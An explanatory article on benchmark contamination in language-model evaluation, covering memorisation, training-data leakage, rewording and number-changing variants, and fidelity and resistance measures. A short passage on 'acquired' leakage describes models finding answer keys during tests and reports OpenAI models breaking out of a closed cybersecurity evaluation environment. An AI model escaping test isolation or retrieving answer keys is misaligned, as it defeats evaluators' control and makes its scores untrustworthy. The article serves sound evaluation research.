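# Preventing memorised answers in model evaluation: noise, fictitious variants, domain transfer and the limits of unlearning

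## What a memorised answer is and how it misleads a test

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment, or token. In pretraining, developers first train it on an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, adjusting its internal numbers (its weights) to improve its predictions. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. Post-training then uses smaller and more carefully chosen material: worked answers to questions, pairs of better and worse replies, and problems that software can mark automatically. All of this is training data, and a test question can enter it at any stage.

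A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that evaluators give to many models to compare them. MMLU, one of the most widely used, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The score is usually the share of questions a model gets right. Researchers publish most benchmarks so that others can check their results, but anything public on the web may end up in the training data of later models.

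Suppose a test includes the school problem "Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left?" The answer is 19. A model can produce 19 by multiplying and subtracting, or because the question and its answer appeared together in training, which made "19" the most likely continuation. In the second case, 19 is a memorised answer, meaning that the model produces it because training stored it, in words or as a fact, rather than because the model worked it out from the question. Contamination is the broader term for any information about a test's answers that reaches the model by a route other than the ability being tested.

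### One score, two explanations

In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) compare an evaluator to an examiner with two students who both score 92%. One student worked through every question and the other had the answer key beforehand, but the examiner can't tell from the marks which is which.

A little algebra makes the difficulty exact. Let *m* be the share of questions whose answers a model has stored, and *r* the share of the remaining questions that it can work out. If stored answers always come out correctly, the score is

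*s* = *m* + (1 − *m*)*r*

A score of 0.92 could come from an able model with *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.92, or from a model with *m* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, which fails four out of five of the questions it has not memorised. Adding questions from the same published set only measures *s* more precisely. An evaluator needs a second measurement in which *m* is close to zero and *r* is unchanged, which altered questions are meant to provide.

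Sometimes a model's written working reveals that it recalled an answer. The system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.5 reproduces an answer to a question from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for schools. The question asks for a probability as a fraction in lowest terms, and then for the sum of the numerator and denominator. The model's working ended at 27,903/32,768, whose numerator and denominator add up to 60,671, but it then gave the correct answer, 237. Anthropic took the jump as a sign of memorisation. The transcript is not quite proof, because the working had reached the right count, 27,904, before wrongly subtracting one, and 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, which gives 237. But Anthropic also found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-generated answers in the training data, which makes recall the more likely explanation.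 Evaluators cannot rely on such inconsistencies to detect memorisation, because a model can recall an answer and still write a sound derivation beside it.

### How answers get into training data

A test can enter the training data without anyone cheating, because crawlers copy web pages that contain it. Developers try to filter these pages out. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed documents that contained five or more exact question-and-answer pairs, shared more than 40% of their 20-token sequences with an evaluation, or included a canary string, an arbitrary marker that benchmark authors embed so that developers can find and exclude the file. The AIME material got through all three filters.

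Word-for-word copies of test items can be rare in training data. *FLUX* (2026) reports that 243 of the about 62 million documents in a training corpus overlapped with nine benchmarks, most often MMLU. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found that 161 of 36,934 test items shared a 13-gram (a run of thirteen consecutive words or tokens) with DCLM, a large filtered web corpus.

Such counts cover only exact text. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion threads, text distilled from other models, and synthetic data can all remain after a developer removes exact copies. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such material in the training data of Olmo 3, which the model's developers publish. They searched a 1% sample of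 the pretraining data and all of the post-training data for the texts closest in content to each test item. They then used a second language model to judge whether a match was a "semantic duplicate", meaning that learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. The best single standard filter removed only 6.5% of the duplicate pairs for CodeForces, and all the filters together removed 10.87% there and 0.57% for MBPP. They also found that one of Olmo's post-training sets contained at least 49.5% of the test questions themselves from ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since fixed this error.

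The 100% for MBPP needs careful interpretation. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the match is an ordinary helper function that does the same. Programmers often write such functions, so the match does not mean that anyone leaked the benchmark. Counting every exercise with at least one hit among a hundred candidates also magnifies the errors of the judging model, which accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs. They may also have undercounted duplicates, because the judging model missed many true ones and they searched only a small fraction of the pretraining data. The broad finding is more reliable than the exact percentages.

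### Text, fact and template

Memorisation has no agreed definition. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) distinguishes several grades of it, from exact reproduction of a string, through near copies and links between named entities, to facts and concepts that a model can restate in new words. Three kinds of stored material matter to someone designing a test, and each needs a different countermeasure.

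The first is the exact text of an item. If a model has stored the pencil question as a string that ends in 19, changing the numbers is enough to expose this, because the stored answer is now wrong.

A stored fact is harder to get around. "What is the capital of Australia?" can take any wording in any language, and a model that holds the fact will still answer correctly. The same goes for past economic figures in a test of forecasting. Here the evaluator has to ask about something that no training text describes, or else remove the fact from the model. (The pencil question depends on no such fact, since Mira and her pencils exist nowhere outside it.)

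A model can also memorise a template, the solution pattern that a family of questions follows. A model that has stored "buys A boxes of B, gives away C" together with A × B − C will answer correctly whatever the numbers are. To test it, an evaluator must disturb the match between the surface of the question and the pattern, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or an extra step. But "multiply, then subtract" is also what a pupil is supposed to learn, so whether a stored template counts as contamination depends on what the evaluator claims the test measures.

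Spiesberger and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that templates inflate scores. They split benchmarks in half, trained Olmo 3 further on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both. On MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the trained half and the held-out half. On ZebraLogic, it rose by 11.5 points on the trained half and 6.5 on the held-out half. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, and training on texts that were merely similar barely raised MuSR scores. Held-out MuSR scores still rose by 10 to 11 points when duplicates were as rare as the authors estimate they are naturally, about 4 items in 10,000.

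Two things weaken the result somewhat. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark for MuSR, where guessing gives about 24%, so the benchmark may have been too hard to show a real improvement. The training answers also included worked reasoning by a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, so part of the gain may come from learning a better method rather than storing a pattern.

### How often a text has to appear

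A model does not necessarily store a text that appears once in its training data. The best controlled evidence comes from *HUBBLE* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025), which trained pairs of models that differ only in what was added to the data. The standard model learned from ordinary web text. The "perturbed" model learned from the same text with book passages, invented biographies and benchmark questions inserted, each assigned at random to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The models had 1 billion and 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. The insertions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus.

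Memorisation depended on the number of copies relative to the size of the corpus. With the same number of copies, the models trained on 500 billion tokens memorised less than those trained on 100 billion on nearly every task. The larger models memorised from fewer copies than the smaller ones. The finished model did not retain copies inserted only in the first quarter of training, but it retained more than usual when they were inserted only in the last quarter.

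In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy of a question with its answer was enough to raise accuracy on three of the inserted benchmarks. Yet when Wei and colleagues ran standard statistical tests for whether a given text had been part of training, the results for items inserted once were close to guessing.

The same suite also helps distinguish memorising a text from learning the facts in it. Wei and colleagues trained further models in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. Given the rest of the biography, the 8-billion-parameter model still chose the right personal detail in 89% of cases, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. But models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions answered the original questions at chance level. This second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because an 8-billion-parameter Hubble model trained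 on 100 billion tokens scores only 28% on MMLU in any case, and guessing gives 25%.

The WinoGrande benchmark consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers. Wei and colleagues inserted only one sentence of each pair into the training data, and the models trained on it did worse on the other sentence than on questions they had never seen in any form. Altering a question can therefore lower a contaminated model's score below its real ability, as well as remove the benefit of a memorised answer. An evaluator who took the lower score as the true one would underestimate the model.

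Training Hubble models on some of a benchmark's questions did little to improve their answers to unseen questions from the same benchmark, which seems to contradict the findings of Spiesberger and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues scattered bare questions and answers through Hubble's pretraining data, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues trained a finished model on questions with full reasoning attached. Perhaps only leaks in post-training teach a model templates that it can apply to unseen questions. Hubble's thresholds also don't transfer to commercial models, which are larger and so memorise more per copy, but train on far more text, which reduces memorisation.

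### Five kinds of leakage

Angulo and colleagues classify contamination by which remedy fails against it. The table lists their five types, and its last column extends their argument to altered questions.

| Type | What reaches the model | Example | Does altering the question help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The item itself, in any form | The pencil question and "19" on a web page | Yes |
| Derivative | The source from which someone wrote the item | Published case reports behind a private medical test | Only if the variant departs from the documented facts |
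| Temporal | The outcome of the event in question | A "prediction" of a gene discovery that training texts already report | Only if no text records the variant's outcome |
| Distributional | The pattern the items follow | Thousands of similar word problems | Yes, if the change disturbs the pattern |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test itself | A model with web access finds the answer key | No |

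Keeping a test private prevents only direct leakage. Angulo and colleagues say that regeneration, in which a test's author publishes a procedure for producing new items, reduces direct, temporal and distributional leakage. They do not claim that it reduces derivative leakage, since the answer to a new question about a published case report is still in the report. Using an invented case reduces this leakage too, because no report describes it.

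Acquired leakage occurs when a model finds the answer during the test instead of recalling it from training. A coding model may find the correct fix in the version history of the files it is working on, or search the web for the benchmark. Altering the questions does not help if the model can reach the new answer key. The remedies are to clean the test environment, cut off the network and read the record of what the model did. Even isolation can fail. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the closed environment of a cybersecurity evaluation, though accounts differ on whether they reached an answer key.

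The scheme is new and not yet easy to apply. When two outside coders used it on 29 documents, their agreement on individual categories ranged from 0.00 to 0.35, where 1 is perfect, and they often disagreed about whether the "acquired" type applied. None of the 38 system cards, benchmark papers and evaluation reports in the full audit dealt with all five types.

### The pencil question under four treatments

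Noise, in the sense used for test questions, goes into the question or its data; adding random noise to a model's weights is a different technique, which researchers use to look for abilities that do not show in its ordinary answers. The main treatments would handle Mira's pencils as follows:

- Noise rewords the question ("Mira has four packs of six pencils and hands out five", still 19) or changes its numbers (7 boxes of 8, 9 given away, now 47).
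- Fiction adds an invented rule, for instance that in Mira's town every box holds one pencil more than its label states, which makes the answer 23.
- Transfer keeps the structure and replaces the setting: a laboratory receives 4 racks of 6 samples and discards 5.
- Unlearning leaves the question alone and changes the model, so that it no longer holds the question or its 19 but can still multiply and subtract.

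## Adding noise to the wording of a question

Adding noise to a question's wording changes how it reads but not its correct answer, so the old answer key still works. A language model can rewrite thousands of questions this way at little cost.

### The operations

Most published methods combine a small set of edits. Seven of them apply to the pencil question as it stands:

| Operation | The pencil question afterwards |
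|---|---|
| Typing errors | Mira buys 4 boxs of 6 pencils and gievs away 5. How many are lefft? |
| Synonyms | Mira purchases 4 packs of 6 pencils and hands out 5. How many remain? |
| Changed syntax | How many pencils are left if Mira, who buys 4 boxes of 6, gives away 5? |
| Translation | Mira achète 4 boîtes de 6 crayons et en donne 5. Combien lui en reste-t-il ? |
| Back-translation | Mira bought 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gave 5 away. How many pencils does she still have? |
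| Irrelevant context | A meaningless web link, then the original question |
| Relevant context | Term starts on Monday and the class needs something to write with. Mira buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many are left? |

Back-translation sends the question into another language and back again, so that the wording drifts but the language stays the same. Added context pushes the familiar words away from the start of the prompt without giving the model anything it needs for the sum. (Irrelevant clauses with numbers of their own are a different kind of test, because a model may try to use the numbers.)

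Three more edits work only on multiple-choice questions. Suppose the pencil question offers A 14, B 19, C 24 and D 29. Shuffling the options might put 19 under D, so a model that has memorised only the letter B would get it wrong. Rewording the options ("nineteen pencils") is meant to catch a model that has memorised the text of the right one. Adding two wrong options (E 9 and F 34) makes the list unfamiliar, but it also makes the test slightly harder for every model by cutting the chance of a lucky guess from 25% to about 17%.

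In *CLEANEVAL*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues paraphrase and back-translate each question, then use another model to discard versions whose meaning has changed. *Inference-Time Decontamination* describes a method, ITD, that looks for leaked items and rewrites them while trying to keep them equally difficult. *Is Your Benchmark Still Useful?* applies the same idea to programming tests, changing a program's text but not what the program does.

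All these methods assume that a model can recall a memorised answer only when the question is worded as it was in training. If that is true, a contaminated model loses its advantage when the question is reworded and has to work out the answer.

### How far recall depends on the words

An early experiment gave reason to doubt that rewording test questions removes the advantage of having trained on them. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, had a language model rewrite test questions until a search for shared word sequences no longer flagged them. They then trained Llama 2 models on the rewritten questions and tested them on the originals. The 13-billion-parameter model's score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU, and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Training on the original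 GSM8K test questions gave 100%, only 4.7 points higher. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions and options raised the same model's MMLU score to 80.9%.

Yang and colleagues trained models on rewritten questions and tested them on the originals, whereas in a real evaluation a model has been trained on the originals and is tested on the variants. Their experiment is also an extreme case, since the models were trained on the rewritten MMLU questions sixteen times. The Hubble models, which had paraphrased MMLU questions in their pretraining data, showed no such gain, although they could barely answer MMLU questions at all. Yang and colleagues' results still show that a model trained heavily enough on one version of a question can carry the answer over to another, so changing the wording does not guarantee that a model cannot recall the answer.

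More recently, in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) built RedirectQA, a dataset of paired questions about the same simple fact that use different names for the same person or thing. They took 14,672 facts from the database Wikidata and the alternative names from Wikipedia's redirects, the pages that forward a reader from "NYT" to "The New York Times". This gave 15,888 pairs of questions, each with one answer and two names. They tested 13 models, from Pythia with 410 million parameters to GPT-4o mini.

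Small spelling differences, such as a missing accent or full stop, rarely affected whether a model answered correctly. Common misspellings did so more often, and aliases and abbreviations most often. Pythia-12B gave Cape Town as the birthplace of both "J. M. Coetzee" and "J M Coetzee". It identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified Jack Back, one of Guetta's pseudonyms, as an actor.

In a preliminary run on an existing dataset, PopQA, changing the name in the question changed whether Pythia-12B answered correctly in 23.7% of 14,489 pairs. The reported counts imply that the model was right under the standard name in 7,106 pairs and wrong under the alternative name in 2,821 of those, or about 40%. It went from wrong to right in only 608 pairs, but these gains show that the title of a Wikipedia article is not always the name under which a model best retrieves a fact.

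Nishida and colleagues tested whether models store a separate copy of a fact for each name of a person or thing. They counted names in the training data of the models whose developers publish it. The total frequency of all the names predicted accuracy even after they controlled for the frequency of the name in the question, which should not happen if each name had its own copy. For Pythia-12B, this partial correlation was 0.142, compared with 0.074 for the particular name when they controlled for the total. Both correlations are weak, but together they suggest that recall depends partly on the words and partly on something the different names share.

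The edits that best preserve a question, such as small spelling changes, also interfere least with recall. Replacing a name with an alias hinders recall, but it also tests whether the model can match the alias to the original name. Pythia-12B mostly could not. When asked directly whether two names meant the same thing, it scored 0.522, where guessing gives 0.5. A failure under an alias may therefore reflect missing knowledge rather than blocked recall. Larger models within a family also tended to be more consistent across names, so noise may hinder recall less in today's much larger models than in most of those tested.

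Programming tests give a somewhat more favourable result. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) took code from the published training data of two models, LLaMA and StarCoder, and used altered copies as the unseen comparison. In code generation, the models scored 5.62% to 21.82% higher on the originals when the training data held a request together with its solution. They scored no higher when the data held only one of the two, or both in separate places, which suggests that the alterations did not themselves make the tasks harder. But the scores measured textual overlap with a reference solution, which favours a model that reproduces stored text.

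### Fidelity and contamination resistance

A good variant should be as hard as the original for a model that has seen neither, and give no advantage to a model that has seen the original. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns these requirements into two measures, fidelity and contamination resistance.

Let *M* be a clean model, *C* the same model after training on the original questions, *D* the original questions and *D*′ the variants. *R*(*M*, *D*) is the list of results of model *M* on questions *D*, with a 1 for each correct answer and a 0 for each wrong one. The normalised Hamming distance *H* between two such lists is the share of positions at which they differ. Then

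Fidelity = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*), *R*(*M*, *D*′))

Resistance = 1 − *H*(*R*(*M*, *D*′), *R*(*C*, *D*′))

Fidelity is thus the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result, right or wrong, on the original and on the variant. Contamination resistance is the share of variants on which training on the originals leaves the model's result unchanged. Both run from 0 to 1. Ten questions are enough to see how they work:

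| Model and version | Results on questions 1 to 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model, originals | 1111100000 | 50% |
| Clean model, variants | 1111010000 | 50% |
| Contaminated model, variants | 1111111100 | 80% |

The clean model's results differ on questions 5 and 6, so fidelity is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. On the variants, the clean and contaminated models differ on questions 5, 7 and 8, so resistance is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

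Accuracy alone would not reveal either problem. The clean model scores 50% on both versions, even though the rewording made one question harder and another easier. If the contaminated model had scored 100% on the originals, a reader might take its fall to 80% on the variants as proof that the noise worked, although the score would still be inflated by 30 points. Sun and colleagues criticise earlier work for judging a method by how far scores fall or by whether overall accuracy returns to its clean level.

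Resistance also puts an upper limit on inflation. The share of results that changed is 1 − resistance, so accuracy on the variants cannot have risen by more than that. In the example it rose by exactly that much, because every change was from wrong to right.

### Twenty strategies under test

To calculate the two measures, an evaluator needs the same model with and without contamination. Sun and colleagues therefore looked for clean models and contaminated them on purpose. They started with 14 candidates and ran three checks for existing contamination, looking at:

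- whether a model found even the least likely words of a test item unusually predictable;
- whether it gave a higher probability to the items in their published order than in a shuffled one;
- whether it could fill in a wrong option that the testers had hidden.

Four models failed at least one check. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, reproduced too many hidden options from two of the benchmarks. The remaining ten models had between 3 and 34 billion parameters. Passing the checks doesn't prove that a model is uncontaminated, since standard tests in the Hubble experiments barely detected items that had appeared only once in training.

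The five benchmarks were MMLU (1,000 questions from 20 of its subjects), GSM8K, ARC-Challenge (a school science test), TruthfulQA (which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods) and RepliQA (questions about invented texts). Each model was trained on each benchmark in two ways. Mild contamination mixed three copies of every question with 20,000 general training examples. Intensive contamination consisted of three passes over the benchmark alone.

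GPT-4o wrote the variants. Of the 20 strategies, 16 keep the meaning of the question. Eleven of these make a single edit and five combine several. One combination, MPA, adds relevant context, changes the syntax, substitutes synonyms, and rewords, extends and shuffles the options. The table gives results under mild contamination, averaged over the ten models, for the unaltered questions and nine of the strategies.

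| Change | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance | RepliQA fidelity | RepliQA resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 | 1.000 | 0.709 |
| Irrelevant context | 0.948 | 0.885 | 0.996 | 0.709 |
| Back-translation | 0.872 | 0.886 | 0.995 | 0.710 |
| Typing errors | 0.927 | 0.883 | 0.969 | 0.757 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 | 0.964 | 0.773 |
| Changed syntax | 0.910 | 0.882 | 0.968 | 0.776 |
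| ITD | 0.836 | 0.899 | 0.963 | 0.801 |
| MPA | 0.686 | 0.901 | 0.957 | 0.871 |
| Translation into French | 0.801 | 0.888 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 | 0.962 | 0.966 |

Wording noise barely increased resistance on MMLU. No single edit in the table changed it by as much as 0.01. MPA raised it the most, from 0.882 to 0.901, but also changed the clean models' results on 31% of the questions. Under intensive contamination, MPA raised resistance somewhat more, from 0.852 to 0.889. Wording noise helped just as little on GSM8K, the benchmark closest to the pencil question, where the best strategy, ITD, raised resistance from 0.748 to 0.768.

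On RepliQA, by contrast, resistance increased as the wording moved further from the original. Adding a web link before the question had no effect, and neither did back-translation, probably because a good translator returns nearly the same sentence. Typing errors and synonyms helped a little, MPA helped more, and translation into Chinese removed nearly all of the effect of contamination. This is the study's clearest evidence that recall depends on surface form.

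One likely reason translation works on RepliQA but not on MMLU is that a RepliQA answer exists only in the English text the model has just trained on, and the model has to produce the answer itself. In MMLU it only has to pick from a list, often on a subject its earlier training already covered in several languages. The amount of training may matter too. The models that Yang and colleagues trained on Chinese questions could also answer them in English, but after sixteen training passes instead of three.

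Sun and colleagues conclude that none of the 16 strategies gives significantly higher resistance than unaltered questions on every benchmark. ITD and MPA did so on some, including MMLU, TruthfulQA and RepliQA. The criterion is strict because a small improvement is hard to confirm with only ten models per comparison, and on ARC-Challenge the resistance of unaltered questions was already 0.923, which left little room for improvement. The sizes of the gains are more informative than the significance tests, and they are small outside RepliQA.

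In the other four strategies, a language model writes a new question from the old one without preserving its meaning. "Mimicking" keeps the style but changes the concept. For example, a question about the Sun's effect on the oceans becomes one about the Moon and the tides. The remaining three strategies produce questions on the same subject that require the model to recall and understand basic ideas, to apply them, or to analyse how they relate. Sun and colleagues tried these only on ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

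| Strategy | ARC fidelity | ARC resistance | MMLU fidelity | MMLU resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.923 | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Mimicking | 0.763 | 0.951 | 0.696 | 0.912 |
| Remember and understand | 0.766 | 0.979 | 0.655 | 0.971 |
| Apply | 0.728 | 0.951 | 0.658 | 0.942 |
| Analyse | 0.763 | 0.976 | 0.666 | 0.970 |

All four beat the unaltered questions by a significant margin on both benchmarks. The recall and analysis questions reached about 0.97 or higher, so training on the originals hardly affected the results. (The paper's text also gives about 0.97 for the application questions, but its results show 0.94 to 0.95.) However, fidelity was low throughout. For example, one ARC question asks for the products of a reaction between hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide. Its "analyse" version asks how these products compare with those of other neutralisation reactions, which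 is harder and vaguer.

The model that writes such questions also writes their answers, and it can get them wrong. In one case, the model turned a question about two everyday moral scenarios into a question about the philosophical definition of moral wrong, and a human expert rejected the generated answer. An evaluator who uses these strategies has to check the new questions by hand, so rewriting saves much less effort.

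### What the two measures mix together

Resistance falls whenever training on the originals changes a result on the variants, whatever the reason. The model may be recalling the originals, or further training may have changed it more generally, so that some wrong answers become right and some right ones wrong.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of this second effect on the unaltered questions. Mild contamination raised average accuracy on MMLU by 6.9 percentage points and changed 11.8% of the results, so about 9.4% of results must have gone from wrong to right and 2.4% from right to wrong. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 11.5 points and 25.2% of results changed, so about 18.4% were gained and 6.8% lost. Stored correct answers can hardly explain the losses, yet losses make up more than a quarter of the changes that the measure counts on GSM8K. Some of the gains may also come from general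 practice with the format.

Sun and colleagues checked that contamination had not damaged the models. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, on a separate set of instructions and answers, and report that it stayed largely the same. This was true for many models, but Falcon3-10B went from 7.37 to 4.38 after mild contamination with MMLU, and Llama-3.1-8B from 9.23 to 15.06 after intensive contamination with RepliQA. Shifts of that size make it likely that some results changed for reasons unrelated to the test items. Training the clean model on the 20,000 general examples alone, and counting how many of its results on the variants change, would help to separate these changes from those caused by contamination. Resistance below that baseline would then point to contamination.

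Fidelity has a similar weakness, since some agreement between two versions happens by chance. A model that scores 80% on each of two unrelated tests will match on about 68% of paired questions by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A fidelity of 0.76 on ARC-Challenge is not far above that figure, so the new questions may have little in common with the old. Agreement can also be high because a model gets almost everything wrong. Intensive contamination with RepliQA raised the accuracy of Yi-1.5-34B by 92.9 points, so the clean model cannot have answered more than about 7% of those questions correctly, and it could hardly do worse on the variants. The fidelity scores of 0.96 and above on RepliQA therefore mostly reflect wrong answers to both versions. They do not show that a Chinese translation is as hard as the English original for a model that knows the material.

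A good variant can still have low fidelity. A rewording may remove an ambiguity that had misled the clean model, and the measure counts the improvement as a mismatch. Sun and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign that the new test departs from the old one and needs checking. In one of their examples, the MPA version of the TruthfulQA question "At what age can you vote?" specifies the United States. This makes the question clearer but also changes its answer, and the strategy kept the old answer key.

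A human checker might also miss a faulty variant. In the paper's example of MPA, the rewritten question asks how the Sun influences the behaviour and characteristics of ocean waters. The correct option concerns waves, and one of the added "incorrect" options is that the Sun affects the ocean's salinity. This option is also true, because evaporation leaves the salt behind. A clean model that answered the original correctly but picked this option would lose a mark for a reason unrelated to memorisation.

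### Large score drops without a clean model

Two other studies report much larger effects from rewording. Neither compares a model before and after known contamination, so their figures combine any loss of memorised answers with the added difficulty of the reworded questions.

*PertEval* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2024) paraphrased MMLU questions sentence by sentence and changed their format. It reversed the order of the options, replaced the labels A to D with unusual letters, put the options before the question, or asked the model to judge each option separately. Human raters generally found that the paraphrases preserved the original questions better than an earlier method's did. Li and colleagues concluded that the standard test overestimated GPT-4 by 25.8 percentage points and Gemini 1.0 Pro by 38.8.

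Consistent accuracy counts a question only if the model answers both the original and the altered version correctly. It can never exceed ordinary accuracy, so any inconsistency appears as overestimation. The clean model in the ten-question example scores 50% on each version but gets only questions 1 to 4 right in both, so its consistent accuracy is 40%. By this method, the original test "overestimates" the model by 10 points, although the model has never seen any of the questions.

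Li and colleagues found that the decline came mainly from models selecting wrong options alongside the right one, and took this as a possible sign that models had memorised the correct options. A change of format could also cause this. In an ordinary multiple-choice question, exactly one option is right, so a model only has to pick the best one. When it has to judge each option separately, it is more likely to accept a half-true option as well.

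Ghosh, Borah and colleagues (2025), in *ObfusQAte*, went further by disguising trivia questions. They replaced names with indirect descriptions, added plausible wrong answers, or surrounded the question with extra detail. For example, "Who invented the telephone?" became a question about the ingenious person who enabled us to converse across long distances. GPT-4o correctly answered 68.0% of the plain questions, 46.5% of those with indirect descriptions, 25.8% of those with plausible wrong answers and 30.1% of those with extra detail. The average question grew from 11.6 tokens to 116.1 in the longest type.

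Much of this drop probably has little to do with memory. Ghosh and colleagues instructed the model that wrote the variants to make the questions harder and, for the longest type, to include plausible but incorrect facts. Seven annotators reviewed the results, but some faulty items remained. One variant of "What is the capital of Australia?" refers to the principal federal city as X and asks whether X is more populous than one city or rivals another. The answer key still has "Canberra", so a model that answered the question as written would be marked wrong. Ghosh and colleagues also tested whether the questions had been in the training data of two smaller models. On the plain questions, the test scored between 47% and 55%, where guessing gives 50%, so it gives no evidence that the models had memorised even those.

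It is also unclear what would count as success on trivia questions. A model that names Canberra as Australia's capital however noisy the wording is still recalling a stored fact, and a model that fails may have stored the fact but misparsed the question.

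## Changing the numbers, values or answer options

Data noise changes the numbers, values or options in a question, usually so that the correct answer changes too. A recalled answer is then wrong, although it would still be correct if only the wording had changed. The wrong answer can also show why the model failed. For example, if the new question asks how many pencils are left from 7 boxes of 8 after 9 are given away, the correct answer is 47. An answer of 19, the answer to the original question, suggests that the model recalled it, whereas 65 would mean that the model added the 9 instead of subtracting it.

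As before, let *m* be the share of answers a model has stored and *r* the share of the remaining questions it can work out. Let *q* be the share of memorised questions on which the model gives the old answer despite the new numbers. If it can work out memorised questions as often as any others, its score on the variants is

*s*′ = *r*(1 − *qm*)

The earlier model with *m* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.2, which scored 0.92 on the originals, scores 0.20 on the variants if it never gives an old answer and 0.02 if it gives one for every question it has memorised. An evaluator can measure *qm* by counting how often the model gives the old answer, and can then calculate the model's real ability, which in the second case is 0.02 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2. An able model with *m* = 0 and *r* = 0.92 scores 0.92 on both versions.

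### Templates and their constraints

Evaluators usually change numbers with a template, which has variables in place of the values and a formula for the answer. The pencil question becomes "Mira buys *a* boxes of *b* pencils and gives away *c*. How many are left?", with the answer *ab* − *c*. A generator draws the values and calculates the answer. For example, *a* = 3, *b* = 7 and *c* = 4 give 3 × 7 − 4 = 17.

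Unrestricted draws can produce questions that are impossible, too hard or useless against recall, so the template needs constraints:

| Constraint | A draw it excludes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| *c* is smaller than *ab* | (2, 3, 8) | Mira can't give away 8 pencils if she has 6 |
| The answer differs from the original's | (3, 8, 5) | The answer is 19 again, so recall still earns the mark |
| A wrong method gives a wrong answer | (2, 2, 1) | 2 + 2 equals 2 × 2, so a model that adds is marked right |
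| The arithmetic is of the same kind | (5, 5, 3) | 25 − 3 needs no borrowing, but the original 24 − 5 does |
| The numbers are of similar size | (48, 76, 95) | 48 × 76 is much harder than 4 × 6 |

If the variants require more borrowing or use larger numbers than the original questions, a model that makes more errors on harder arithmetic will score lower on them even if it has memorised nothing.

If the generator draws *a* and *b* from 3 to 9 and *c* from 2 to 9, there are 392 combinations. Of these, 231 need borrowing. Eleven of those, including the original, have the answer 19, which leaves 220 usable variants. But all 220 share one solution pattern, so none of them can show that a model is relying on a memorised template.

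### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known benchmark built from templates is *GSM-Symbolic*, which appeared in October 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 questions from GSM8K's test set into templates and drew 50 versions of each, which gave them 50 parallel tests of 100 questions. They checked that the original values satisfied each template's conditions and produced the original answer, and they read ten random versions of every template. They reviewed a version again if fewer than two models answered it correctly.

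Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, each with eight worked examples in the prompt. On the original 100 questions, 21 of the models scored above the centre of their range of scores on the new versions. The drop was clear for Gemma 2 9B and several Phi models and negligible for GPT-4o. Changing only the names affected scores much less than changing the numbers. Scores also varied between the parallel tests, by more than 12 points for Gemma 2 9B. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation for the drop. They also concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning formally.

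Two later analyses found weaker evidence for a decline. One, ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, points out that the variation between tests is about what chance would produce. A model with an 80% chance of answering each question correctly will average 80 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 4, so scores from 72 to 88 are unremarkable. In separate tests of each model, only three of the 25 did significantly worse on the new versions, and one, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better.

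That test can miss a real decline because it uses only 100 original questions. At 80% accuracy, the original score has a standard error of 4 points, so a drop of less than about 8 points will often go undetected. Testing several models together can detect smaller drops. The decline was just significant for the largest models from seven families (*p* = 0.047; the usual threshold is 0.05), but not for the smallest models (*p* = 0.078).

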